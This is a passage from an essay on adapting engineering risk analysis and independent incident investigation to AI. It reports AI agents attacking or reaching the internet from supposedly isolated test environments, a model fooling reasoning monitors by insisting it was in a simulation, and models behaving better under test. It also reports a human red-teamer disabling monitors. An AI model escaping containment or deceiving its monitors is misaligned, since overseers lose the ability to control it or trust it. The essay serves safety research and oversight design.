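These reruns directly test what would have changed the outcome. Investigators can seldom rerun events for people, so they must estimate what a careful driver or a less hurried manager would have done. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues for more research on such methods, which it calls model forensics. The research aims to establish whether a model caused harm by mistake or on purpose. A finding of intent would help justify an expensive response that a company might otherwise resist.

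Anthropic did not find a single root cause for its models' biased reasoning, and searching for one can be misleading. The company believes the attacks would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, but they also would not have happened if the models had been unwilling to attack. An investigator does better to list every condition the attacks depended on and estimate how removing each one would have changed the outcome, both that day and over many similar tests.

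### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Many of the numbers used in risk analysis rest on little evidence. Nobody has data on past losses of control to AI, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and suggest false precision. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, but acknowledge that neither has an agreed measure.

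But an analyst can often settle a practical choice without knowing the exact figures. In the example of the three safeguards, the lab may not know whether pressure raises their failure rate to 30 or 80 per cent, and its estimate of the danger varies from one in 320 to one in 20. In every row of the table, removing the pressure still does more good than adding a safeguard. The lab therefore knows which to try first, but only if its analysis included pressure, because leaving out a cause amounts to treating it as impossible.

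The government study of nuclear power that had implied an accident like Three Mile Island was due relied heavily on fault trees. In 1978 a review panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had also found that small leaks and human errors added more to the danger than the huge pipe break on which designers and regulators had concentrated. In March 1979, a stuck valve and a mistaken response by the operators led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. The criticism of the study's exact probabilities was fair, but its ranking of dangers was sound, and regulators could have acted on it.

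Rough probabilities seem useful for comparing remedies, but much less useful for proving that a catastrophe is unlikely enough to accept. A lab that claimed to have reduced the risk to one in a million would be relying on the part of the analysis that nobody can check.

### Systems that deceive or adapt

The engineers' methods assume that a part fails for reasons unrelated to the inspection. That is true of a valve, but an AI model may behave better during a test, and may look for another workaround once engineers have blocked the first. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day of resuming their tests in July. A fixed failure rate is of little use when hundreds of agents are searching for the weakest point.

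A model can also defeat a safeguard by persuading it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have caught the company's incidents. They would have missed the attack by Claude Mythos 5 because they too accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe either.

Risk analysts can borrow from security, where analysts already assume an intelligent opponent. They test a safeguard by having someone attack it, rather than estimating how often it fails by chance. A progress report from METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also had access to the researcher's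 notes. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning a company can read, would find it very hard to evade the monitors in this way.

Safeguards can also work in different ways, so that one trick does not defeat them all. Anthropic found that its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably, while monitors that read the reasoning afterwards did not. STPA can also account for an opponent, because it does not depend on failures being random. An analyst can treat false information from a model as another reason a supervisor might make an unsafe decision.

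This is a good answer for models that people can still outwit or at least understand. It gets weaker as models improve, because a test by a human attacker reveals little about a system that plans better than the attacker. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, no analysis of this kind could show that a superintelligent system was safe. An analyst could still report that its safety can't be shown, which would be a reason not to build the system.

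### Analysts under pressure

Risk analysts often depend on the organisation that wants to go ahead. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while its engineers had thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

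A written safety case does not protect against this. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. The normalisation of deviance had affected the process that should have caught it. In the earlier calculation, the analysis is therefore another safeguard that fails under pressure.

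Outsiders help only if they are independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research showing that in many supposedly external audits, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, sets the scope and may be able to block publication of bad results. The investigation at OpenAI had some of these weaknesses.

There are known ways to make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. Developers could pay into a common fund, a regulator could assign auditors in rotation, and the law could give auditors a right to publish serious findings. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports a proposal by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, who want a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. The body could demand documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could open an investigation only when clear triggers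 were met, and the law would protect some confidential information.

An independent investigative body would remove the company's control over the investigation. It would face political pressure, however, since a government that fears falling behind China may not want to hear that its leading lab should stop. The few organisations with enough expertise to help would still need good relations with the labs for their other work. The NTSB reduces the political pressure by having no power to regulate, so it does not have to defend rules it wrote. In the Uber case, it criticised Arizona's oversight as well as the company.

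A company's lawyers may also dislike thorough analysis. If a lab records a danger and goes ahead anyway, the record is evidence of recklessness, whereas a lab that never looked can at worst be accused of negligence. American law partly addresses this problem in aviation by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by being frank with investigators. A similar rule for AI would have to let victims prove their case with other evidence, or it would protect careless companies as well as candid ones.
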